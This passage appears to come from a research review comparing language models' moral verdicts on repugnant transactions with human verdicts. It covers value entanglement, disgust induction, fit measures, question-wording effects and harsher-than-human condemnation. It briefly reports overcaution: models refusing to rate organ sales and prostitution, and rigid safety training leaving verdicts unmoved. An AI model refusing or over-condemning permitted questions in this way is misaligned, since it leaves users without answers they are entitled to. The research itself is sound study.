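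The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each combination of two sets of feedback and two algorithms, which produced eight trained models. One set of feedback rewards following instructions and telling the truth, while the other stresses being helpful and harmless. The weights the models put on information, kindness and image changed most in the first quarter of preference training. Roughly as expected, the first set raised the weight on information and the second generally raised the weight on kindness. But Qwen still put more weight on information than Llama did whichever feedback and algorithm the researchers used, and less weight on image.

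Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the choice of feedback. Their results support the claim about the base model better than the claim about pretraining data, because both starting models had already gone through instruction training at the companies that made them. The lasting difference could come from pretraining, that earlier post-training, or both. The new training also made only one pass through the data at each stage, and longer training might have brought the models closer together.

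Weighing honesty against kindness also differs from weighing a patient's life against the dignity of the body. If the pattern carries over, two companies could train different base models on identical feedback about kidney sales and still end up with models that judge the sales differently.

### Moral worth and market price

A verdict on a sale draws on at least two kinds of value, moral (how wrong the sale is) and economic (whether the price is fair). In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral, economic and grammatical goodness separate.

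The study used 17 sentences about actions that ranged from admirable to terrible. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" was one of the best, and selling fake cancer drugs to desperate patients was one of the worst. The grammar test used four versions of each sentence, with increasing numbers of errors. The price test also used four versions, each with an irrelevant background object at a different price level. For example, the kidney donor notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another. This made 68 sentences for each test. Models rated the sentences on scales from −10 to +10, and the price scale ran from nearly nothing at −10 to more than a million dollars at +10.

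People's ratings of a sentence's grammar were almost unrelated to their ratings of its morality, with a correlation of 0.05. Many models were much worse at separating the two. Human raters gave 8.22 for grammar to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, while Qwen 2.5 7B gave it −3.77.

For the price test, the table shows how closely each model's price ratings followed its own moral ratings and how closely they followed retail prices (on a logarithmic scale). The price ratings should not have followed the moral ratings at all.

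| Model | Correlation with its moral ratings | Correlation with real prices |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

OLMo's ratings of a watch's value depended mainly on whether someone nearby was behaving well. The largest commercial models almost entirely avoided this mistake. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-OSS 20B did far better than the much larger Qwen3 235B, and across all the models, parameter count predicted almost nothing about performance. Cho and colleagues suspect that training methods matter more, because models from the same family tended to behave alike, though there are exceptions, such as GPT-5.4 and its Nano version.

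Moral content distorted the models' ratings of price and grammar, but price and grammar had little effect on their moral ratings. In nearly every chat model, moral ratings had a correlation of about 0.98 with people's.

To test whether moral information caused the errors, the researchers changed the activations inside three open models. Activations are the long list of numbers a model uses to represent a sentence. The researchers computed a moral direction, *d*, by averaging the activations for 48 sentences about very good acts and subtracting the average for 48 about very bad ones. While each model rated prices, the researchers replaced its activations *x* with *x* − 2(*d*·*x*)*d*, which reverses the part along the moral direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

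The models rated prices more accurately when the researchers reversed the moral part. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 when they intervened at the most effective layer. Grammar ratings also improved, and the other two models showed the same pattern. The intervention made Qwen's moral ratings less accurate, as expected, but did not affect its ratings of unrelated qualities such as the size of animals. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other ratings. Removing the moral part instead of reversing it did not work reliably, and the researchers don't know why.

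They also found the overlap in base versions of the three models, so post-training is not needed to produce it. They suggest that it arises because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike, and that post-training may strengthen it by rewarding all kinds of good answers in the same way. They did not test either idea.

For repugnant transactions, the practical danger is in questions about money. A couple might ask a model how much it would be fair to pay a surrogate. If the model's estimate is lower because its training associates surrogacy with wrongdoing, it will recommend underpaying her. Hild and Schmidhäuser found that people object more to a sale between unequal parties when the price is low, so a model that underestimates what a kidney is worth could also misjudge whether an offer exploits the seller.

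No one has shown this happening. The test's questions were about watches and coats in the background, never about the item for sale, and the only kidney mentioned was a gift. The error also differs from a taboo trade-off, in which someone who refuses to put a price on a child still knows what the child's coat cost.

### Disgust and other emotions

Leuker and her colleagues found that repugnance correlates with disgust and anger in people's ratings of transactions. A model has no physical disgust response, but its training text contains many examples of people condemning what disgusts them. Two studies in 2026 tested whether emotional cues change a model's moral judgments.

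Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced disgust in several small and medium-sized open models, either by telling the model in the prompt that it felt disgusted or by adding a pattern associated with disgust to its activations. The models then read short stories about cruelty, cheating and violations of purity, such as a man eating his dog after a car has killed it. They rated on a five-point scale whether each act was wrong, whether it deserved punishment, and how harmful it was.

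Both methods generally made the models condemn the acts more, by an amount that varied with the model and the method. With or without disgust, the models condemned an act more when they rated it as more harmful, and this link was most robust in models that reasoned before answering. Disgust therefore seems to have raised condemnation generally without making it arbitrary. But the harm ratings came from the same models, so the link shows that the models' answers were consistent with one another and is little evidence of how well they tracked actual harm.

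A small Qwen model also gave buying and selling prices for ordinary goods such as a mug or a notebook. Without any induced emotion, it would pay $7.89 on average and sell for $5.17. After a prompt told it to feel disgust, these figures fell to $4.82 and $3.18. Earlier experiments had found that disgust lowers both prices in people too. Adding disgust to the model's activations lowered the selling price to $4.12 but raised the buying price to $10.14, which does not match the result in people. The comparison with people is weak because the model would pay more than it would sell for even without induced emotion, while people usually ask more for a thing they own than they would pay for it.

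In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested whether the emotions of the person in a story affect how models judge what that person did. They took 4,678 morally contested situations from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation twice, adding a positive emotion to one version and a negative emotion to the other. In one situation, someone buys a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of getting a dog from a shelter, a purchase many people disapprove of. The buyer feels joy in one version and remorse in the other. Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

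Qwen-3-8B's ratings changed most, rising by 1.21 points on average for positive emotions and falling by 1.15 for negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24. Disgust and anger lowered acceptability sharply, but remorse raised it, perhaps because the models treated regret as a mitigating factor. GPT-5.1 chose emotions to suit each situation, so the situations themselves may explain some of the differences between emotions.

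In a second test, the models judged claims about what someone deserves. The claims came in groups of four nearly identical versions, two reasonable and two unreasonable. Adding a negative emotion led Llama-3.1-8B to rate the unreasonable versions higher on average than the reasonable ones in 20 percent of the groups, compared with 3 percent for GPT-5.1. Saim and Jiang did not ask about perceived harm, so their results cannot show whether the changed verdicts still tracked it.

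They also asked four people to rate 100 of the forum situations. Positive emotions raised these ratings by 0.20 points on average, and negative emotions raised them by 0.25. The researchers conclude that people do not share the models' bias. Four raters are too few to establish that, particularly when negative emotions led one to lower the ratings by 0.26 points and another to raise them by 0.85.

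The resemblance to human repugnance is therefore limited. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists still dispute how reliably a passing feeling of disgust makes people judge more harshly. The models may therefore respond to disgust more consistently than people do. When a prompt tells a model to feel disgusted, the model may just apply a common belief about how disgusted people behave. The researchers saw signs of this in the models' written reasoning, which was calm in tone and used the emotion as a premise. This objection applies less to adding disgust directly to the activations, but the added pattern might carry general negativity too.

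Neither study measured judgments about whether other people should be free to do these things, which is the question that matters for repugnance. The nearest measure was whether an act deserved punishment. The experiments show that disgust can push a model's verdict toward condemnation, but not that anything like disgust is involved when a model condemns a kidney sale in an ordinary conversation.

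### What nobody has traced

The largest gap in the research is which pretraining texts lead a model to its verdict. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study, and *Value Entanglement* compared base and finished models on the overlap between kinds of value, not on the verdicts themselves. These studies cannot show whether a model that condemns kidney sales does so because of statutes, crime reports, sermons or all three.

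A direct test would be to pretrain the same model twice, once with the documents about organ sales and once without them, and ask both versions about kidney sales after every stage of training. If the verdicts matched, the model must have inferred its view from related subjects, such as prostitution, slavery or the sale of blood. That is quite possible, since the models in the survey experiment carried their leanings over to questions they had never seen in training. Pretraining a large model twice is expensive, but researchers could start with a small one.

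Even a complete search of a model's training text might miss the source of its verdict. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, and Liu and colleagues found that the smaller model can pick up the larger one's opinions even when none of those answers respond to explicit opinion questions. A small model could therefore acquire its verdict on kidney sales from a larger model's answers about other subjects.

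## Do models reproduce human verdicts?

No published study appears to have compared a language model's ratings of a list of repugnant transactions with people's, although Leuker and her colleagues have collected human ratings of 51 transactions that could be used for such a test. The closest evidence on models comes from questions about the price of a snow shovel, a doctor who reports fraud and patients who compete for a kidney. Models often rank actions in much the same order as people do, but the strength of their judgments and the reasons they infer for an action can differ from people's.

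### Measuring a match

Suppose that people and a model rate the same transactions from −1 (completely unacceptable) to 1 (completely acceptable), with 0 as neutral. A researcher can average the human ratings of each transaction and find the straight line that best predicts the model's ratings from them:

model rating = *a* + *b* × human rating

*a* is the rating the line predicts for a transaction that people rate as neutral. If *a* is negative, the model judges such a transaction more harshly than people do. The slope *b* is how far the predicted model rating moves when the human rating moves by one point. If *b* is above 1, the model's verdicts are more extreme, in approval as well as in disapproval. A negative *a* and a slope above 1 are both forms of exaggeration. Flattening means that the model's ratings of a transaction vary less between countries, or between people in one country,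 than human ratings do.

Many comparisons report only the correlation between model and human verdicts, which equals 1 when the plotted points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever its slope. You therefore cannot tell from a correlation whether a model exaggerates or flattens the differences between human verdicts, as three invented cases show.

| Invented case | Human ratings | Model ratings | Correlation | *a* | *b* |
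|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four transactions, more extreme model | −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Four transactions, harsher model | −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.9, −0.5, −0.1, 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | 1 |
| One transaction in three countries | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The more extreme model's ratings have a range of 1.8 points, while the human ratings have a range of 1.2, so the slope is 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5. The harsher model rates everything 0.3 points lower than people do, so it gives a disapproving rating to a transaction that people mildly approve of. In the three-country case, the human ratings differ by 0.8 points and the model's by 0.2, a quarter as much. The model ranks the countries correctly, but anyone who relied on it would think the countries nearly agreed.

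An unbalanced list of transactions can make these figures misleading. If a researcher tested the more extreme model only on the two transactions that people dislike, its average rating would be −0.6 and the human average −0.4. The model would seem harsher than people, although it rates the other two transactions higher than people do. A good test therefore needs some widely accepted trades, such as life insurance, as well as sales of kidneys and votes.

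The slope is also hard to interpret by itself. For the best-fitting line, *b* equals the correlation multiplied by the model's spread and divided by the human spread. If a model's ratings are as spread out as people's but have a correlation of only 0.6 with them, the slope will be 0.6. This could be mistaken for mildness, but it comes from disagreement about which transactions are worse. A straight line also doesn't suit every model. In games about dividing money, *Outraged AI* (2025) found that models punished far more often as soon as a split was slightly unfair, but hardly more often than that as it became very unfair.

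### The price of a snow shovel

The best-known survey question about price gouging describes a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked 107 people this question by telephone in Toronto and Vancouver for *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986). Respondents could call the increase completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair, and 82 percent chose one of the last two. With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be seven points higher or lower.

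People accepted some price rises. In another of the survey's questions, a local shortage raises the wholesale price of lettuce by 30 cents a head, and a grocer raises the retail price by the same amount. The increase was acceptable to 79 percent of respondents. Kahneman and colleagues explain the difference by "dual entitlement", the idea that customers are entitled to the usual price and the firm to its usual profit. A firm may raise prices to protect that profit, but not to earn more from a shortage. The grocer only recovers a higher cost, while the hardware store's extra $5 is all profit.

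Later surveys support this account, but also find that most people object to price increases even without an emergency. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (2019) describes a study by Maxwell of 72 students in Florida. Of these students, 86 percent thought a price increase was unfair when a hardship such as a storm had pushed up demand, and 69 percent thought so when demand had risen for ordinary reasons.

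The shovel question only partly measures repugnance, because it asks about fairness rather than a ban. Respondents may also have imagined themselves as the customer rather than as an outsider to the sale.

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) gave the same question to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He varied the new price ($16, $20, $40 or $100) and the wording (the store "raises" or "changes" the price). He also told the model to answer as someone with a particular political outlook, from socialist to libertarian.

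The results broadly resembled human opinion. None of the simulated people accepted a price of $40 or more, and answers generally became more tolerant from the political left to the right. Simulated moderates and libertarians accepted both $16 and $20, but simulated conservatives, oddly, found every increase unfair. The choice of verb changed only one answer, when simulated socialists went from "unfair" to "very unfair" at $20 if the verb was "raises".

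At the original price of $20, the model's answers match the 1986 survey poorly. Horton notes that about 37 percent of Americans called themselves moderates in 2021. If all of them accepted the increase, at most 63 percent of the public could object, well short of the survey's 82 percent. He suggests that inflation has made a $20 shovel seem less outrageous, which is plausible, but the model may also have misrepresented what moderates think. The evidence is also thin, because his chart appears to show only two answers for each combination of price and politics, one for each verb. The model always answered in an assigned role, so the test did not measure the verdict it would give an ordinary user.

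In a later version of the paper, Horton and his coauthors repeated the experiment, collecting 2,400 answers and scoring them from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair). On average, socialists scored 1.4 points below moderates, and libertarians 0.9 points above. Conservatives scored 0.3 points above moderates, so the odd result from GPT-3 had disappeared. Raising the price by $50 lowered the score by only about 0.3 points. Politics alone accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the answers, and price alone for 4 percent.

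Real shoppers probably don't divide so neatly by party. The later version warns that a model may produce a caricature when a prompt gives it only a social or demographic label. The 1986 survey did not report answers by political outlook, so it can't show how large the divisions should be. Comparing a model's answers about the shovels and the lettuce would be more informative, because the survey has human figures for both. A model that judged both price increases unfair would agree with the 82 percent of respondents who objected to the shovel increase, but it would miss the principle behind their judgment.

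No one appears to have put the shovel question to the leading models of 2026 and to a new human sample at the same time. The nearest recent work does not cover price gouging, but it tests whether newer models share money illusion, the human habit of thinking about sums of money without allowing for inflation. In the 1986 survey, 62 percent thought it unfair for a company to cut wages by 7 percent when there was no inflation, but only 22 percent objected to a 5 percent raise during 12 percent inflation, which leaves workers about equally worse off. Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025), in *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, twelve scenarios from a 1997 survey on money illusion.

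### Easy cases and divided ones

Studies of moral judgment more broadly have found that models and people agree very closely. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 comparison in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological research. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings.

A model's ratings can correlate strongly with human ratings and still contain large errors. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) cites a study by Grizzard and colleagues in which the model's averages correlated almost perfectly with the human ones. But the model's ratings differed from the human averages on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

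Agreement is also high when people and models choose between two labels, such as "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong". Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 short moral problems from an existing benchmark and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority on 88 or 89 percent of the problems. Agreement was lower, between 82 and 88 percent, on problems about justice, which asked whether someone's expectation of being treated a certain way was reasonable. These problems are probably the closest to questions about who may sell what to whom.

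Contested transactions are likely to be harder for models than most of these problems. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and models chose which patient should receive a donated organ. Some choices had an unambiguous answer, but on those that had divided people, models often departed from the human majority. For example, they often did not treat having dependent children as offsetting a patient's record of serious crimes, even where people were willing to weigh one against the other.

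That study is about giving kidneys to patients rather than buying them from donors, so it provides no direct evidence about sales. It does suggest that a high score on a broad moral test is little evidence of how well a model matches human judgments on kidney sales or surrogacy, where people are divided. The majority view is also a weaker standard in such cases. If 52 percent of a country approves of paid surrogacy, a model's disapproving answer matches the view of nearly half the population, but a test that scores agreement with the majority counts it as simply wrong.

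*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. It found that 52 of them compared the models' judgments with some reference standard, and only 10 examined whether a judgment was one that a reasonable person could hold.

### The same verdict with different motives

A model may give the same verdict as people while understanding the situation differently. Wu and Dreher tested this with a story about whistleblowing. In the story, a hospital physician bills an insurer for services nobody provided. A colleague finds out and either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper.

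In earlier research on this story, two groups of 125 and 742 people rated Bauer on 16 traits of moral character and 12 possible motives, using a six-point scale. The motives were of four kinds: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility. Wu and Dreher collected 200 answers from each of five models for every version of the story. They told the models to answer as Germans whose ages, genders and student status roughly matched those of the human groups.

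The models reproduced the overall pattern of the character ratings. Across the four versions of the story, their average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller human group, who read the story as something that had just happened in their own team. The table compares how much the models' ratings and that group's ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

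| Rating | People | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +2.27 | +2.61 |
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +2.60 | +3.52 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | +0.26 | −0.20 | +0.49 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +3.62 | +3.93 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.73 | −3.07 |

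People thought better of Bauer for reporting the fraud, but they did not think it showed a greater wish to help others, and they suspected more hostility toward Schmitt. By contrast, all five models judged that Bauer had a greater wish to help, and three judged that Bauer was slightly less hostile.

In the character ratings, too, a high correlation can hide large differences between models and people. Llama's ratings changed half as much as people's, and gpt-oss's changed about twice as much. Llama rated keeping quiet and going to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08), yet its correlation with people across the four versions was 0.92. Wu and Dreher warn against relying on correlations based on only four averages.

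People who thought Bauer wanted to harm a colleague rated Bauer's character lower. This link was weaker in four of the five models, but many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can make such a link look weaker than it is.

The study is also limited because it used a single story, its analyses were not planned in advance, and none of its models is among today's strongest. Whistleblowing also differs from a sale. But the result matters for repugnant transactions because people's verdicts on them often depend on what they believe about the parties. For example, someone may condemn a kidney broker as a predator or excuse him as a man who keeps patients alive. If a model misjudges why people act, researchers can't correct it by shifting all its ratings, as they could if it were uniformly too harsh.

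Similar differences appear when models and people name the principles behind a verdict. For their commonsense problems, Machidon and colleagues let people and models choose from ten principles, including harm, honesty, justice and freedom. They measured the overlap between two respondents as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. The average was 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two of the leading models and 0.35 between a person and a model. Models therefore agreed with people only somewhat less than people agreed with one another. The larger difference is that the two models agreed with each other much more than people did.

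People and models can explain a verdict in different words even when they nearly all agree on it. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), participants read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and that someone had called the man more likely to be a doctor. People and two models rated the speaker negatively. People often called the remark "sexist", while the models' explanations used blander words such as "gender" and "outdated".

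A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, and people don't always explain their own verdicts well either. Changing a fact and checking whether the verdict changes is a more reliable test. In the 2017 kidney survey, for example, support for paying donors was higher when a public agency paid than when the patient did. A model might give kidney sales the average American rating but base it on the sanctity of the body. Its rating should then stay the same when the agency pays, so it would no longer match the American average.

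Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule for a good purpose. They altered the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a relative. In a survey of 132 people, the relative had the largest effect, raising support for breaking the rule by 12 percentage points. Most models responded more to the benefits.

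How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether its answers would change as theirs did when the researchers spelled out the benefits or the suffering. GPT-4o Mini matched people's position on 65 percent of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a small open model, matched it on only 35 percent. But once those details were added, the changes in OpenHermes's answers were closer to the changes in people's answers than GPT-4o Mini's were. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results are still a good reason to test a model on several versions of a kidney sale, with different sellers, payers and prices.

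### Wording, order and missing answers

A model's answer to a moral question can depend on details that have no moral importance. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study by Takemoto in which models decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto labelled the two options "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the models' decisions changed, and often reversed.

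The researchers found a second problem in how the earlier study built its scenarios. Some kinds of victim appeared more often under one label than the other, so a model that merely favoured "Case 1" could seem to prefer saving the young or the fit. After the researchers balanced the labels, some models showed no clear preference in several of these comparisons. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the same flaw could spoil a test about transactions. If "acceptable" is always listed first, a researcher can't tell whether a model approves of surrogacy or just tends to choose the first option.

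The usual remedy is to ask each question in several ways and average the answers. Sauter and Schirmer used three forms of each question, put the options in both orders and repeated every combination ten times, which gave 60 answers for each dilemma. But a model that always chooses the first option will approve of a kidney sale in half the trials and condemn it in the other half, so its average will be neutral even though its answers depend only on the order of the options. Researchers therefore need to report how much the answers vary with order and wording, as well as the average.

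Some changes of wording do alter the moral content. In the Heinz dilemma, a man steals a drug that he cannot afford for his dying wife. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all eight models, when pressed to decide, called the theft justified. The study attributes this rare unanimity partly to the story, which presents the price as exploitative and says that the man has tried everything else. Describing a kidney seller as "desperate" and the buyer as "wealthy" would similarly build part of the verdict into the question.

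Ordinary rewording can also change a model's answers. In the larger version of Horton's shovel experiment, the researchers translated the question into other languages and back into English, then ran it again. The gap between simulated socialists and moderates shrank from 1.4 points to 0.6, and liberals, who had been stricter than moderates, became slightly more tolerant. Libertarians stayed about as far above moderates as before. Researchers who used only one wording could have reported either pattern as how the model generally links politics to views on prices.

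Refusals also make a model's verdicts hard to measure. When Oh and Demberg repeated the self-driving car study with Llama 2, about 20 percent of the answers did not clearly pick an option. They excluded these answers, as the earlier study had done. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether kidney sales are acceptable and gets 40 yeses, 40 noes and 20 refusals. If the researcher drops the refusals, approval is 50 percent. If the model had been made to choose every time, approval could have been anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

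The distortion is worse if refusals cluster on certain transactions. A model that rates loans and life insurance but often declines to rate organ sales and prostitution will have few usable ratings for the most condemned transactions. If the comparison leaves those transactions out, the model's verdicts will seem to cover a narrower range than people's. Counting every refusal as condemnation would be equally wrong. The safest course is to publish each transaction's refusal rate next to its rating.

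### Answers the model has already read

Many of the questions in these studies, and the human answers to them, were published decades ago. A model may match the 1986 survey because its pretraining text includes the paper and many textbooks and articles that repeat the 82 percent figure. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers they reviewed used fixed sets of test cases, and they warn that newer models may have trained on the widely available sets.

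Horton checked for memorisation by asking GPT-3 for the results of another experiment he was repeating, in which people divided money. Its answers for the share of people who chose a certain option in four versions of the game were 59, 57, 43 and 16 percent. The true figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52, so it could not recite the results. But a model may learn the gist of a finding without the numbers, and today's models have memorised far more than GPT-3 had. Horton and his later coauthors also argue that learning true things about human behaviour from social science makes a model a better predictor. That argument is reasonable when the aim is to forecast a survey, but less helpful when it is to predict a model's verdict on a transaction nobody has studied.

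Changing the details of a question helps rule out copying. The 1986 survey has no answer for a $40 or $100 shovel, so GPT-3 could not have copied its verdicts on those prices from it. But there are also no human figures to compare those verdicts with. Roth and Wang's twelve averages for surrogacy, prostitution and kidney exchange have been public since 2020, so a model trained after that may have had them in its training data. Testing whether a model can work out such verdicts itself would require new stories and new respondents whose answers stay unpublished until the model has given its own.

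## Do models condemn more strongly than people do?

A model can rank wrongs in the same order as people and still judge them too strongly in three ways. Its average verdict can be harsher than the human average, its answers can bunch at the ends of the scale, or it can give a firm answer where many people hesitate.

The harsher model and the more extreme model in the previous section's invented cases make the first two errors. A model makes the third error if, for example, it never chooses "I can't decide" when one in three people given that option do.

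The evidence comes mainly from games about dividing money, remarks about women doctors and choices between kidney patients. Researchers found that models exaggerated in some of these settings but not in others.

### Harsher averages

The largest gap in ratings comes from *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, in which Vitali and Banaji repeated experiments that Cao and colleagues published in 2019. Respondents read that "Person X" had said a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who performed surgery. They rated this remark for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The median ratings of 348 people were between 3 and 4, while GPT-4o's median was 2 on every item and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1.

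In a related experiment, respondents could give Person X up to 30 cents. People gave less to a Person X who favoured the man than to one who called the two equally likely. Claude gave nothing to the Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to the other, while GPT-4o gave 14 and 15 cents. GPT-4o's harsh rating therefore had almost no effect on how it treated the person, though neither model had real money to give.

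The study's title accuses the models of hypocrisy, because they had just used sex in their own estimates of who was a pilot. But there is a more charitable explanation for part of the gap. In another experiment in the study, both models almost always estimated that exactly zero percent of nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery must be a doctor, the man is no more likely to be one than the woman, and Person X is wrong. People thought some nurses do perform surgery, in which case Person X could be right. The models may have rated the statement less accurate partly because they disagreed with people about how many nurses perform surgery. This explanation works less well for similar remarks about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, which the models also condemned.

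Most models were also harsher than people in a test of whether it can be right to harm some people for the good of others. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models how strongly they agreed with statements such as the claim that it is sometimes "morally necessary for innocent people to die as collateral damage". People's average agreement was 3.31 out of 7. Of the 11 models that answered consistently enough to score, nine agreed significantly less than people did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.53. One small model, Mistral 7B, was close to the human average, and another, Yi-6B, was higher, at 3.72.

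Both tests cover subjects somewhat different from repugnant transactions. In one, Person X makes a remark that many people consider sexist, and developers probably train their models to be careful about sexism. The other uses a statement about collateral damage, whose victims did not consent, whereas the parties to a repugnant transaction do.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer. It took short descriptions of wrongdoing, which psychologists had sorted by the kind of value each one offends, and compared each model's ratings with the average human rating. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely.

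This matters because, as Goenka and van Osselaer found, American liberals object to markets in the body mainly as exploitation and conservatives mainly as a violation of sanctity. If the pattern in the models' ratings carries over to transactions, models will be harsher than the average person about price gouging and more lenient about horse meat. They might judge the same kidney sale too harshly when a question stresses the seller's poverty and too mildly when it stresses the dignity of the body. An average over many transactions could hide both errors. Inducing disgust also raised condemnation in experiments by Tak and colleagues, but the models in these comparisons answered without it.

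### Answers at the ends of the scale

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models' answers with those of European survey respondents, has a simple measure of how extreme a respondent is:

extremeness = average distance between the respondent's answers and the midpoint of the scale

On a 7-point scale, someone who answers 3 and 5 has an extremeness of 1, and someone who answers 1 and 7 has an extremeness of 3. Unlike the slope in the previous section, extremeness does not depend on whether the model and people agree about which transactions are worse.

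Researchers have to calculate how extreme each person's rating is and then average those values, because a sharply divided public can have a moderate average rating. Comparing a model's single answer with that moderate average would make almost any model look extreme.

Claude gave Person X the lowest possible score for fairness and justness in all 840 runs, and for accuracy in 99.6 percent of them, so the scale cannot show whether Claude would have condemned a worse remark more strongly. The experiments with other occupations suggest that neither model distinguished between jobs as people did. People condemned Person X strongly when the remark was about a doctor, less strongly when it was about a butcher or firefighter, and not reliably when it was about a construction worker. Both models clearly condemned the remark about all three manual jobs, and as strongly for a butcher as for higher-status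 work.

*Outraged AI* tested this loss of gradation more systematically, with a game in which an outsider can give up points to punish unfairness. Two players have earned 30 points together, and one of them divides the points, with splits ranging from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour. The outsider has 10 points and can cut the divider's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of them, which varies from 0 to 9. The other player gains nothing from the punishment. In the study, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults each played 60 rounds as the outsider. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each played the game 1,017 times, taking on the age, gender and personality scores of a different human player each time.

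People punished more often as the split became more unfair and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people overall. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds. The models' punishment rates jumped between the 15:15 and 16:14 splits, then stayed about as high up to 20:10. The price of punishing generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it cost more.

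A sharp threshold like this is a different error from being uniformly too strict. People seem to treat a 16:14 split as a small wrong that may not be worth paying to punish. The models behaved as if any unequal split broke a rule, so they differed most from people in the mildest cases. A model that judged prices this way would condemn a shopkeeper for adding $5 to the price of a generator after a storm about as firmly as for tripling the price. Making all its verdicts milder would not fix this, because the model would still judge the two increases about equally.

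However, the human average could rise smoothly even if each person had a sharp threshold. If one person starts punishing at 16:14, another at 18:12 and another at 20:10, the group's punishment rate rises gradually. The simulated players may differ from people mainly because nearly all of them have the same threshold. Researchers would have to compare individual players to find out, because graded individual judgments could produce the same human average.

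The setup of the game may also have made the models look harsher. In the main experiment, both people and models reported their emotions before deciding whether to punish. In a follow-up experiment, reporting emotions made punishment more likely, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. The models also had nothing at stake when they paid to punish. A point was worth only a hundredth of a yuan to the human players, but they still punished less as the price rose.

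The outsider in this game resembles someone who objects to a repugnant transaction, because the split does not affect him. But the player who receives the smaller share has to accept it, so an unfair split is closer to an ordinary wrong than to a sale that both sides want.

Models can also shift their answers much more than people do, or much less. Sauter and Schirmer asked whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. When they spelled out the consequences, people's views shifted moderately, while some models reversed their answers completely. On assisted death, vivid descriptions of the patient's agony changed people's answers but not most models' answers, which Sauter and Schirmer attribute to rigid safety training. Assisted death is closer to a contested transaction than a platform ban is, so when models judge contested transactions, they may also underreact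 to details that people find important.

### Lost indecision

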